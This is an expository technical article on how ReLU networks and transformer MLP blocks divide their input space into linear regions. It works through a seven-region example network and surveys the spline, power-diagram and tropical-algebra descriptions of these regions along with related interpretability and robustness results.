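# Linear regions and polytopes in ReLU networks and transformer MLPs

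## How a ReLU network divides its input space

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose units apply the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network divides the space of its possible inputs into regions with flat sides. Within each region, it computes one affine map (a linear map plus a constant), x → Ax + b, where the matrix A and vector b are fixed for that region. The whole function can be very intricate because of the number and arrangement of its regions. The maps of neighbouring regions agree on their shared border, so the function is continuous and piecewise linear.

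Theorists have long used the number of regions to measure how complicated a function a network can express. The regions also interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a trained network's weights what it computes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the regions as basic parts of such an explanation, alongside or in place of single units. A polytope is a convex region with flat sides, and in this literature it may extend to infinity. The picture is exact for ReLU networks, so they are the place to start. It is only approximate for most current language models, which use smoother functions than ReLU.

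### Units, layers and the transformer MLP

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number in its input list x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The total, w·x + b, is the unit's preactivation. The unit then applies its activation function, here ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and outputs the result. A unit is on when its preactivation is positive and off when it is zero or negative. Units with the same inputs form a layer. The layer computes ReLU(W·x + b), where each row of the matrix W holds one unit's weights and the vector b holds the units' biases. Its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

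Without an activation function, depth would add no expressive power. Two affine layers in a row compute W2·(W1·x + b1) + b2 = (W2·W1)·x + (W2·b1 + b2), which is a single affine layer. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls the activation function the source of expressive power.

The output of a single ReLU unit bends along a hyperplane, the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. The unit outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane, and on the other its output grows in proportion to the distance from it. The weights determine the hyperplane's orientation and, for given weights, the bias determines how far it lies from the origin.

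Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have layers of this type in their MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. At every position in the text, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each block adds its result to it. Attention blocks, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP blocks, which work on each position separately (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). An MLP block expands the stream's vector with one matrix, typically to four times as many dimensions, applies the activation function to each entry, projects the result back to the original width with a second matrix, and adds it to the stream. The MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

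In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as the presence of a car wheel in a picture. A direction is a vector in a layer's activation space that researchers take to represent a feature, with a larger activation along it meaning that the feature is more strongly present. A unit or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. For example, Black and colleagues show a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Activity along one of these directions also registers along others, but a ReLU can remove this interference as long as it stays below the unit's threshold.

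A method that works well on the rest of the transformer is hard to extend to MLPs because of the same threshold. Elhage and colleagues studied small models that had attention blocks and no MLPs. With the attention patterns held fixed (the numbers that determine how much each position takes from every other), the remaining steps in such a model are all matrix multiplications. They could therefore expand the output into a sum, with one term for each path from an input token to the output, and examine each term separately. This doesn't work for an MLP block in general because ReLU(a + b) is generally different from ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). Suppose two paths each deliver 0.6 to a unit with bias −1. Either path alone leaves the unit off, but together they produce an output of 0.2, and there is no natural way to credit that 0.2 to one path or the other. The method still works within a single region,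 where no unit switches, because the MLP is affine there and can be multiplied out along with everything else.

### The affine map of a region

Take a network with two hidden layers:

y = W3·ReLU(W2·ReLU(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

The activation pattern of an input x is the list of which units are on and which are off when the network runs on x. Some papers, including Black et al., call it a spline code. The pattern can also be defined for any group of consecutive layers, where x is the input to the first layer in the group.

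For the chosen input, ReLU does something very simple. It multiplies the preactivation of each unit that is on by 1 and the preactivation of each unit that is off by 0. A diagonal matrix does the same job. Let D1 have a 1 on its diagonal for every first-layer unit that is on, a 0 for every one that is off, and zeros everywhere else. Then the first layer's output is D1·(W1·x + b1). With D2 built in the same way for the second layer, the network becomes

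y = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

and multiplying out gives

y = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1·x + c, where c = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3.

All of the network's nonlinearity is now in D1 and D2, which depend on x only through the activation pattern. Every input with the same pattern therefore gets the same two matrices, and so the same product and the same constant. The set of inputs that share one pattern is an activation region, and the formula gives its affine map. In deeper networks, each extra layer adds one W and one D to the product. Each D removes the off units, so every region has its own smaller, affine network.

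Finding the map for an input x doesn't require listing all the regions. Running the network once on x gives the pattern, and the pattern determines the map. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) notes that the matrix of a region is the network's Jacobian there, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Computing the Jacobian is an even shorter method, since ordinary deep-learning software does it automatically.

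Nair and Hinton (2010) described this division around the time rectified linear units became popular. Their paper, *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, is mainly about replacing the binary hidden units of a probabilistic model with rectified ones. Near the end, they consider data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere and units with zero bias, each of which cuts the sphere in half. The same units are active throughout each resulting region, so the model is linear there, and each region has a different linear model. A modest number of shared parameters therefore yields exponentially many linear models, which Nair and Hinton saw as an advantage. They also noted that the switch from one linear model to the next happens exactly where a unit's input is zero, which avoids jumps.

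Glorot and colleagues (2011) applied rectified units to deep networks. In *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) then wrote the hidden layer with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, as above. They observed that counting the linear pieces of a network with one hidden layer is the classical problem of counting the parts into which a set of hyperplanes divides a space. Their paper and a sequel by some of the same researchers made the number of regions a standard measure of a network's expressive power.

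### A network with seven regions

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is large enough to show everything that matters:

h1 = ReLU(x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2)
h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)
y = h1 + h2 − 2·h3

The units h1 and h2 form the first layer, and h3 belongs to the second. The output also uses h1 and h2 directly, but the network can be written in the formula's form if the second layer contains a copy of each. Since h1 and h2 are never negative, ReLU leaves the copies unchanged. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses the same kind of copying units in a worked example. W1 is then the identity matrix and b1 is zero. W2 has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with b2 = (0, 0, −1). W3 is the single row (1, 1, −2), and b3 is zero. Each copy is on exactly when its original is on, so the states of h1, h2 and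 h3 are enough to identify a pattern.

At the input (2, −1), h1 is on with value 2, h2 is off, and h3 is on because its preactivation is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. So D1 has the diagonal (1, 0), and D2, which covers the two copies and h3, has the diagonal (1, 0, 1). The product W2·D1·W1 has the rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). D2 leaves these unchanged, and W3 combines them into (1 − 2, 0) = (−1, 0). The constant is −2 times the bias −1 of h3, or 2. The map is therefore y = 2 − x1, which gives 0 at this input, as does the direct calculation 2 + 0 − 2·1 = 0. The same map applies wherever the activation pattern is the same, which is the region x1 > 1 and x2 ≤ 0.

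The same procedure gives the rest:

| h1, h2, h3 | Inputs | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on, off, off | 0 < x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 |
| on, off, on | x1 > 1, x2 ≤ 0 | 2 − x1 |
| off, on, off | x1 ≤ 0, 0 < x2 ≤ 1 | x2 |
| off, on, on | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 1 | 2 − x2 |
| on, on, off | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 |
| on, on, on | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 |

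Three units allow eight combinations of on and off, but the table has only seven. The missing one is off, off, on. When h1 and h2 are off, both output 0, so the preactivation of h3 is −1 and h3 must be off too. No input produces the missing pattern, so its region is empty. Patterns can also be impossible within a single layer. Sattelberg and colleagues give a network for the exclusive-or problem whose two hidden units switch along parallel lines, x + y = −1 and x + y = 0. For the second unit to be on and the first off, x + y would have to be both at least 0 and at most −1. Impossible patterns are part of why a network has far fewer regions than its number of units might suggest.

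In the seven-region network, the output depends only on the sum h1 + h2. It rises with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then falls at the same rate, so the graph has a ridge of height 1 along the border where h3 switches. The size of an input can therefore matter as much as its direction. At (0.4, 0.4) the output is 0.8. Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.8) keeps the direction but turns on h3, and the output drops to 0.4, whereas a purely linear network's output would have doubled. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in an image classifier, which classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up the hidden activations the picture produced.

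Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, compare the matrix products that give the slope on the two sides of a border. The factors are the same except for one diagonal entry, which belongs to the unit that switches, so the products differ by a column times a row. The column gives the effect of the unit's output on the network's output through the active units after it, and the row gives the dependence of the unit's preactivation on the input through the active units before it. For h3, with h1 and h2 both on, the column is the number −2 and the row is (1, 1). Turning h3 on adds (−2, −2) to the slope, which changes it from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), as in the last two rows of the table. The output changes by −2·(x1 + x2 − 1), which is zero on the border, where the two pieces have to agree.

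### Why activation regions are convex

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The inputs on one side of a hyperplane form a half-space, which is convex. The overlap of any number of half-spaces is also convex, because a segment whose ends lie in all of them stays in all of them.

Each entry of an activation pattern restricts the input to a half-space. For a first-layer unit, on means w·x + b > 0 and off means w·x + b ≤ 0. Second-layer preactivations are not affine in x over the whole input space, but once the pattern fixes D1 they equal W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2, which is affine, so each second-layer unit adds one more half-space. This expression is correct only where the first layer has the states in D1, which the first-layer inequalities already require. Repeating the step for every later layer shows that an activation region is the intersection of one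 half-space per unit, and therefore a convex polytope. In the seven-region network, the only bounded region is the triangle where h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves convexity for every piecewise linear activation function. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Its D matrices have that factor in place of the zeros on the diagonal, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

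### Why later boundaries bend

A first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane. A unit in a later layer switches along what the literature calls a bent hyperplane. The border of h3, where h1 + h2 = 1, is an example. Where x1 is negative, h1 is 0, so the condition is x2 = 1 and the border is horizontal. At (0, 1) it meets the border of h1. Beyond that point h1 equals x1, so the condition becomes x1 + x2 = 1 and the border runs diagonally down to (1, 0). There h2 turns off, the condition becomes x1 = 1, and the border continues straight down indefinitely. Both bends lie on the border of an earlier unit.

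A later unit's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Within one activation region of the earlier layers, the later unit's inputs are all affine functions of x, so its preactivation is also affine and it switches on or off along a piece of a single hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick state this as a lemma that holds for all weights and biases outside a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn values satisfy it with probability 1.

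The pieces of a later unit's border must also join up, and *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) gives a formula that shows why. When an earlier unit turns on, the later unit's preactivation changes by λ times the earlier unit's preactivation, where λ is the total weight that leads from the earlier unit to the later one through active units. The earlier unit's preactivation is zero on its own border, so the change is zero there, and the old and new pieces of the later border meet that border at the same place. For example, when h1 turns on, the preactivation of h3 goes from x2 − 1 to x2 − 1 + x1, with λ = 1, and both expressions are zero at (0, 1). If h3 gave h1 a weight of 0, λ would be 0 and the border would not bend. A weight of 3 would make the middle piece 3·x1 + x2 = 1, a steeper line through the same point.

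A bent hyperplane, unlike a flat one, can have disconnected parts or form a closed surface. For example, a second-layer unit with the preactivation ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) − 1, which equals |x1| − 1, switches along two parallel lines, x1 = 1 and x1 = −1. Adding ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) to the preactivation gives |x1| + |x2| − 1, and the boundary becomes a closed diamond around the origin. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which three first-layer lines divide the plane into seven regions and one second-layer unit adds a closed ring of six segments. The ring passes through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, for a total of thirteen. A fourth straight line could have split at most four regions, so adding depth can produce more regions than putting the same number of units in a single layer.

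Gaines and Bi prove that the average region of a ReLU network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours, regardless of width and depth, for all weights outside a set of measure zero. With two inputs, the limit is four. The borders of the seven-region network consist of nine segments and rays, each separating two regions, so its regions have an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours.

### Activation regions and linear regions

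A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network's output is a single affine function. It depends only on the function the network computes, whereas an activation region depends on which units are active. In the seven-region network, the linear regions and activation regions are the same because all seven maps in the table are different.

Changing one weight in this network makes its linear regions differ from its activation regions. If the output weight on h3 is 0 instead of −2, then y = h1 + h2. The unit h3 still turns on and off where it did before, so there are still seven activation regions, but h3 no longer affects the output. The output is 0, x1, x2 or x1 + x2, depending on the signs of x1 and x2, so the linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane. For example, the triangle and the unbounded region beyond its diagonal side have merged into one linear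 region. In Grillo and Montúfar's formula, the column for h3 is now 0, so crossing the border where h3 switches doesn't change the linear function.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that a linear region is always a union of activation regions, apart from points on the borders, so there are never more linear regions than activation regions. They also show that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions. Training is unlikely to produce a weight of exactly zero, but regions can also merge without such a coincidence. If every unit in some layer is off, the layer passes on a constant, and differences between patterns in earlier layers have no effect on the output. Suppose the second layer consists of the single unit ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), whose value is the output. Wherever h1 + h2 is 1 or more, the output is 0. Three activation regions join there into one linear region, which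 is not convex because it contains (2, −5) and (−5, 2) but not their midpoint. Grillo and Montúfar prove that for generic weights, which exclude exact coincidences, only a layer that is entirely off can make a border invisible in the output.

Many papers have treated the two notions as one, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in use that are not equivalent. Some are based on activation patterns and others on the function alone, and they differ on whether a region must be connected, convex or of full dimension. For one small network with six hidden units, three of the definitions give 3 regions and the others give 4, 5 and 7. The definition that gives 7 counts activation patterns, two of which occur only on sets with no area. Confusing the definitions has led to small errors in published proofs and algorithms. Stargalla and colleagues don't recommend a single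 definition, because the right one depends on the purpose. By contrast, the seven-region network has seven regions under all six definitions. If its output weight on h3 is set to 0, it still has seven under the two definitions based on activation patterns, but four under the rest.

For interpretability, the activation region is a finer unit than the linear region, and each one corresponds to one activation pattern. The pattern shows which units were active, including units whose effect never reaches the output, so two inputs with different patterns may still get exactly the same affine map.

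## Describing each layer as a max-affine spline

A spline is a function that uses a different simple formula on each region of its domain. In an affine spline, every formula is an affine map, so ReLU networks compute affine splines. Approximation theorists studied such functions long before deep learning, and Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) applied that field's methods to neural networks in *Mad Max*. They showed that each layer of a ReLU network is a spline that can be described without listing its regions separately. Black and colleagues later drew on this work for their polytope view of interpretability.

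### A spline that chooses its own regions

To define an affine spline in general, one has to give the regions as well as the affine map on each. This makes it awkward to fit to data, because moving a border changes which data points each piece has to fit. A max-affine spline avoids the problem by taking the maximum of R affine functions:

s(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (a_r·x + b_r)

The vector a_r is the slope of piece r and the number b_r is its offset. The output at x is the value of the largest piece there, so the region of piece r is the set of inputs where that piece is largest. For max(0, x − 1, 2x − 3) on the number line, the first piece is largest up to x = 1, the second from 1 to 2, and the third beyond 2. Raising the offset of the third piece from −3 to −2.5 moves the second border from 2 to 1.5.

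A max-affine spline is always convex because it is a maximum of affine functions. Convexity means that the line segment between any two points on the function's graph never passes below the graph. Conversely, any continuous function that is convex and piecewise affine is a max-affine spline.

A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x + b), so it is a max-affine spline with R = 2 pieces, the constant 0 and the preactivation w·x + b. Several other common operations are also max-affine splines. In the table, z is the preactivation and η is a number between 0 and 1.

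| Operation | Pieces | R |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and z | 2 |
| Leaky ReLU | ηz and z | 2 |
| Absolute value | −z and z | 2 |
| Max-pooling | the entries of the group it pools | size of the group |
| Average pooling | the average | 1 |

Max-pooling, which image classifiers use to shrink their layers, outputs the largest entry of a small group. It therefore has regions of its own, with borders where two entries tie for largest. The sigmoid is neither convex nor piecewise affine, so it isn't a max-affine spline. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions in many transformers, aren't either, but Balestriero and Baraniuk used soft codes, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, to extend the theory to smooth functions.

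### The operator for a whole layer

A layer with K units is a stack of K max-affine splines that share an input. Balestriero and Baraniuk call it a max-affine spline operator. For an input with D entries, its slopes fill a tensor A with K × R × D numbers, and its offsets fill an array B with K × R numbers. Output k is

max over r = 1, …, R of (A_{k,r}·x + B_{k,r})

where A_{k,r} is the slope vector of piece r in unit k. In the first layer of the seven-region network, K, R and D are all 2. The off pieces have slopes A_{1,1} = A_{2,1} = (0, 0), the on pieces have A_{1,2} = (1, 0) and A_{2,2} = (0, 1), and all four offsets are 0.

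For a particular x, each unit's output depends only on its winning piece. The slopes of the winning pieces form a K × D matrix A[x], their offsets form a vector B[x], and the layer's output is A[x]·x + B[x]. For a ReLU layer, A[x] and B[x] are D1·W1 and D1·b1 from the previous section, and the list of winning pieces is the activation pattern.

The same notation covers convolutions, which are affine maps with repeated weights, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With a skip connection, each factor in the network's matrix product becomes a sum of two matrices, one for the layer and one for the skip connection. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each set of layers that a signal can pass through while skipping the rest. This resembles the sum over paths that Elhage and colleagues used for transformers without MLPs, but here the terms hold only within one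 region.

### Why the network as a whole isn't convex

Each unit's output is a convex function of its own layer's input, but the network's output is usually not a convex function of x. In the seven-region network, along the line x2 = 0, the output is 0 at x1 = 0, 1 at x1 = 1 and 0 at x1 = 2. A convex function that is 0 at both ends could not exceed 0 in the middle.

The output weight of −2 on h3 is responsible. The unit h3 alone is still convex in x, because both of its incoming weights are positive. Substituting the formulas for h1 and h2 gives

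h3 = max(0, x1 − 1, x2 − 1, x1 + x2 − 1)

which is a max-affine spline with R = 4. Multiplying it by −2 turns the upward bend into a downward one.

A layer preserves convexity if raising an input never lowers any of its outputs. ReLU has this property, so only negative entries in the later weight matrices can break convexity. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that a network with no negative weights after its first layer is a single max-affine spline from input to output. They state that this condition is also necessary, but it is only sufficient. For example, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) has a negative output weight but equals x1, which is convex.

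Networks need negative weights because many useful functions, including the ridge in the running example, aren't convex. With negative weights, a composition of only two operators, the second affine, can approximate any continuous function. Balestriero and Baraniuk bound the squared error by a constant divided by the number of hidden units, where the constant depends on the regularity of the target function.

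### Regions as a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram divides space among a set of centres by giving each point to the nearest one. A power diagram does the same after subtracting a number, called the centre's weight, from each squared distance. A larger weight gives a centre a larger region. These weights are unrelated to the network's weights. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* that every layer of this kind divides its input space into a power diagram. They call the centres centroids and the weights radii.

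The proof for a single unit is a matter of completing the square. Since ‖x − a_r‖² = ‖x‖² − 2a_r·x + ‖a_r‖², it follows that

2(a_r·x + b_r) = ‖x‖² − (‖x − a_r‖² − ‖a_r‖² − 2b_r)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for all pieces, so the piece with the largest value is the one with the smallest ‖x − a_r‖² − (‖a_r‖² + 2b_r). This rule defines a power diagram with centres a_r and weights ‖a_r‖² + 2b_r. If a language model always outputs the token with the highest score, its output layer also forms a power diagram, because the highest score is the largest of a set of affine functions.

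A layer has many units, but each chooses its largest piece independently. Together, their choices maximise the sum of the selected pieces. This sum is again affine, and its slope is the sum of the selected slopes. The argument for one unit then applies to the whole layer, with one piece for every pattern:

- centre of a pattern = the sum of its selected slopes
- weight of a pattern = the squared length of its centre, plus twice the sum of its selected offsets

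In a ReLU layer, the off units contribute nothing. The centre is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on.

The four centres for the first layer of the seven-region network are the corners of a square. The last two columns show the rule applied to the input (2, −1).

| h1, h2 | Centre | Weight | Squared distance | Distance minus weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
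| on, off | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| off, on | (0, 1) | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| on, on | (1, 1) | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The input therefore lies in the second row's cell, which matches h1 being on and h2 off. With equal weights, the border between the cells of (0, 0) and (1, 0) would lie halfway between these two centres, at x1 = 1/2. The extra weight of 1 moves it to x1 = 0. By the same calculation, the other border lies at x2 = 0, so the cells are the four quadrants. If both units had a bias of −1/2, all four weights would be zero, and the diagram would be an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Balestriero and Baraniuk used this special case to connect the layers to k-means clustering, which also assigns each data point to the nearest of a set of centres.

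The second layer divides each first-layer region by a separate power diagram, whose centres are the second layer's centres multiplied by the transpose of A[x], the first layer's matrix for that region. For example, take h3 alone, without the copying units; it has weights (1, 1) and bias −1. Where h1 and h2 are both on, A[x] is the identity. The centre for h3 off is (0, 0) and the centre for h3 on is (1, 1), each with weight 0, so the border is the line halfway between them, x1 + x2 = 1. Where only h1 is on, the centre for h3 on becomes (1, 0) with weight −1, and the border is x1 = 1. Where both are off, the two centres coincide at (0, 0), with weight 0 for h3 off and −2 for h3 on. No point is assigned to the centre with the smaller weight, so the pattern off, off, on is again impossible.

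### What is new in this description

Much of the max-affine spline description gives new names to existing objects. The matrix A[x] is the region's matrix, the code is the activation pattern, and the centre is the sum of the rows of the layer's Jacobian. The regions are the same convex regions that the hyperplanes cut out.

The max-affine description adds a test for convexity and a common treatment of ReLU, leaky ReLU and max-pooling. The centres also make it easier to see how closely a layer's regions depend on each other. A layer of 50 ReLU units has about 10^15 possible patterns, but all of their centres are sums of vectors from the same set of 50 weight vectors. Changing one unit's weight vector moves the centre of every pattern in which that unit is on, which is half of all the patterns. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that training cannot in general change one region without affecting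 others. The same structure makes it quick to find the region that contains an input, since the layer needs only 50 comparisons, whereas a search through an arbitrary power diagram would have to check every centre.

The positions of the centres, however, depend on more than the regions. Suppose h1 were ReLU(2·x1) instead of ReLU(x1), and every weight applied to h1 were half as large. The network would compute the same function with the same borders, but the centre (1, 0) would move to (2, 0) and its weight would rise from 1 to 4. The distance between two centres can therefore change without any change in the network's behaviour. Centres can also lie outside their own regions. Balestriero and colleagues computed the centres for an image classifier and found that they moved away from their regions as more layers subdivided the input space.

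### Rows of the map as templates

In a classifier with one output per class, each row of a region's matrix corresponds to one class, and the score for that class is the inner product of the row with the input, plus an offset. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the row a template, by analogy with matched filters, which detect a known signal by taking its inner product with the data. The template depends on the input because the matrix changes from region to region. It is also a row of the network's Jacobian, and interpretability researchers already used such rows as saliency maps, which show the pixels that affect a decision. For smooth networks, the row and the offset give only a first-order approximation of the score.

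Balestriero and Baraniuk plotted the templates for a photograph of an airplane and saw shapes that resembled an airplane or its negative. The resemblance is weak evidence that the network has learned what airplanes look like, because a network that had memorised its training images would also produce airplane-shaped templates. They showed this in an idealised calculation that allows a separate matrix for every training image and limits the size of the templates. The best template for the correct class is then a positive multiple of the image, and the best template for every other class is a negative multiple.

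The offset can matter as much as the template. In the running example, the input (2, −1) has the template (−1, 0) and the offset 2, which exactly cancels their inner product of −2. Balestriero and Baraniuk measured the offset's effect on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network with biases and batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each layer's preactivations, and it classified 80.6% of the test images correctly. When they left the offset out of the prediction, accuracy fell to 34.6%. A network trained without biases or batch normalization had no offset and reached 76.0% with templates alone. Templates can therefore be enough to classify images well, but for an ordinary network with biases, a picture of the template may omit most of what decides the class.

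They also added a training penalty that pushes the rows of the final weight matrix towards being orthogonal, so that the templates overlap less. This improved test accuracy, averaged over 15 runs per setting, on CIFAR10 and the harder CIFAR100 without changing the architecture.

### Why separate clusters are hard to generate

In *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*, Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020) applied the theory to generators, networks that turn a random vector into a sample such as an image. On each region, a generator is a single affine map with matrix A, which scales volumes by √det(AᵀA). If no two random vectors give the same sample, the probability density of a sample is the density of its random vector divided by this factor.

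The formula helps to explain why generators struggle with data in well-separated clusters. Because a generator is continuous, it cannot jump from one cluster to another, so some random vectors always map to points in the gap. To make these samples rare, the generator has to greatly stretch the regions that cross the gap and compress those that land in the clusters. A generator trained on 25 separate Gaussian clusters had volume factors from about 0.002 to 55, but even this range did not stop it from producing points between the clusters. Penalties on large weights, a standard way to stabilise training, make such extreme differences harder to reach.

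### Centres in place of activations

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for features among the centres. Interpretability researchers usually look for directions in a layer's activations, but a direction may carry information that the rest of the network does not use. A centre summarises what the network does with an input, so it should be less sensitive to unused information. Walker and colleagues compute it by summing the rows of the Jacobian, which took 10 to 15% longer than extracting activations in their experiments.

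To test the idea, they coloured pictures of clothing and varied how well the colour predicted the type of garment. A linear classifier could recover the colour from the trained network's activations even when colour was useless for the task, but could recover it from the centres only to the extent that colour was relevant. They also scored each unit in one MLP layer of GPT2-Large by how far the centre moved when they manipulated that unit. A unit that earlier researchers had linked to predicting the word "an" scored higher than about 99.8% of the units in that layer.

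These results support the use of gradients more than they support the power diagram. GPT2-Large has smooth activation functions, so its sum of gradients isn't the centre of any exact region. Walker and colleagues also don't explore the centres' weights, and the centres don't determine the regions without them. The sum can also be zero even when the outputs depend on the input. For example, a module with outputs x1 and −x1 has Jacobian rows that cancel, so its centre is zero everywhere.

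### Massive activations and distance from the borders

In many large language models, a few entries of the hidden vector, called massive activations, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argued in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these entries push a network's internal representations away from the borders where units switch.

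The distance from a vector v to a unit's hyperplane is |w·v + b| / ‖w‖. For h3, whose inputs are h1 and h2, the vector (1, 1) lies about 0.7 from the hyperplane. Raising the first entry to 100 increases the distance to about 71. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, making one entry large enough puts a vector at least any chosen distance from every hyperplane in a layer. The entry must dominate the others, and its weight in every unit must be large enough that the remaining entries can't cancel its effect. A unit with zero weight on the large entry fails the second condition, because raising that entry doesn't change the distance to the unit's hyperplane. A second theorem extends the result to ReLU networks with skip connections, which carry the large entry from layer to layer.

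In the experiments, they drew a small neighbourhood around each data point, followed it through the network, and counted the units that were on at some of its corners and off at others. They then set the largest entries to zero in a small image transformer (ViT Tiny), a GPT trained on Shakespeare, and the language model Pythia 160M. The last column shows how often a prediction stayed the same under an adversarial attack, which is a small change to the input that an algorithm designs to alter the prediction.

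| Model | Borders nearby | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 47.6 → 62.0 | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% |
| GPT | 11.7 → 43.1 | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 2,483 → 3,256 | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen entries had little effect on any of these measures. This is good evidence that the large entries keep borders away from the data. The evidence that they also make a network robust is weaker, because removing them also lowered ordinary accuracy, and some of the lost stability may reflect general damage. During the training of the larger Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew, nearby borders became fewer, and resistance to attacks rose, but the fact that these trends coincided doesn't show which one caused another.

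The theorems also leave out attention and normalization. In these transformers, normalization rescales the hidden vector before each MLP block, which limits the size of the entries the units receive. Fahradyan and colleagues present their argument as an application of spline theory, but their proofs rely on the distance to a hyperplane and use no centres or templates. The plain region picture already provides that distance.

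## Describing a network in tropical algebra

The max-affine description works on one layer at a time, because negative weights in later layers usually make the whole network non-convex. Tropical algebra describes the whole network as one convex function minus another. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that every ReLU network with whole-number weights has this form, and their proof shows how to find the two functions layer by layer.

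### Arithmetic with maximum and plus

Tropical addition, written ⊕, takes the larger of two numbers, and tropical multiplication, written ⊙, adds them. For example, 3 ⊕ 5 = 5 and 3 ⊙ 5 = 8. Tropical powers are repeated tropical multiplication, so x to the power 3 is x + x + x, or 3x. Tropical division is ordinary subtraction. Most familiar rules of algebra still hold, including the rule for multiplying out brackets. The main exception is that tropical addition has no inverse. For example, if 5 ⊕ z = 5, then z could be any number up to 5.

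A tropical monomial is a constant tropically multiplied by powers of the variables. With two variables, it is the affine function c + a1·x1 + a2·x2 in ordinary notation, where the exponents a1 and a2 are non-negative integers. A tropical polynomial is a tropical sum of monomials, so it is the maximum of several affine functions. It is therefore a convex max-affine spline with non-negative integer slopes.

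A tropical rational function is one tropical polynomial (the numerator) minus another (the denominator). Both polynomials are convex, but their difference need not be, so a tropical rational function can describe the ridge in the seven-region network.

In this notation, ReLU(z) is 0 ⊕ z. The sum h1 + h2 in the seven-region network is then a tropical product, which multiplies out in the usual way:

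(0 ⊕ x1) ⊙ (0 ⊕ x2) = 0 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ (x1 ⊙ x2) = max(0, x1, x2, x1 + x2)

Each of the four terms belongs to one activation pattern of the first layer. Let S stand for this polynomial.

### Which networks have a tropical form

Zhang and colleagues proved that networks with integer weights, real biases, and either ReLU or no activation function in each layer compute exactly the tropical rational functions.

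A tropical rational function can be turned into a network by using the identity max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q to compute maxima with ReLU units. Comparing the terms in pairs halves their number with each layer, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of terms. If the numerator and denominator have four terms each, the theorem guarantees a network of at most four layers. The seven-region network has three, counting the output layer.

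Arora and colleagues (2018) had already shown, without tropical algebra, that ReLU networks with real weights compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. The tropical version adds a link to tropical geometry, which studies the shapes that tropical polynomials define.

The weights have to be whole numbers because they become exponents. Rational weights can be made whole by multiplying them by a common denominator. For example, if a layer has the weights 1/2 and 1/3, multiplying its weights and biases by 6 turns the weights into 3 and 2. Because ReLU(6z) = 6·ReLU(z), the layer's output also grows by a factor of 6. Multiplying the biases in later layers by 6 then keeps every border in place.

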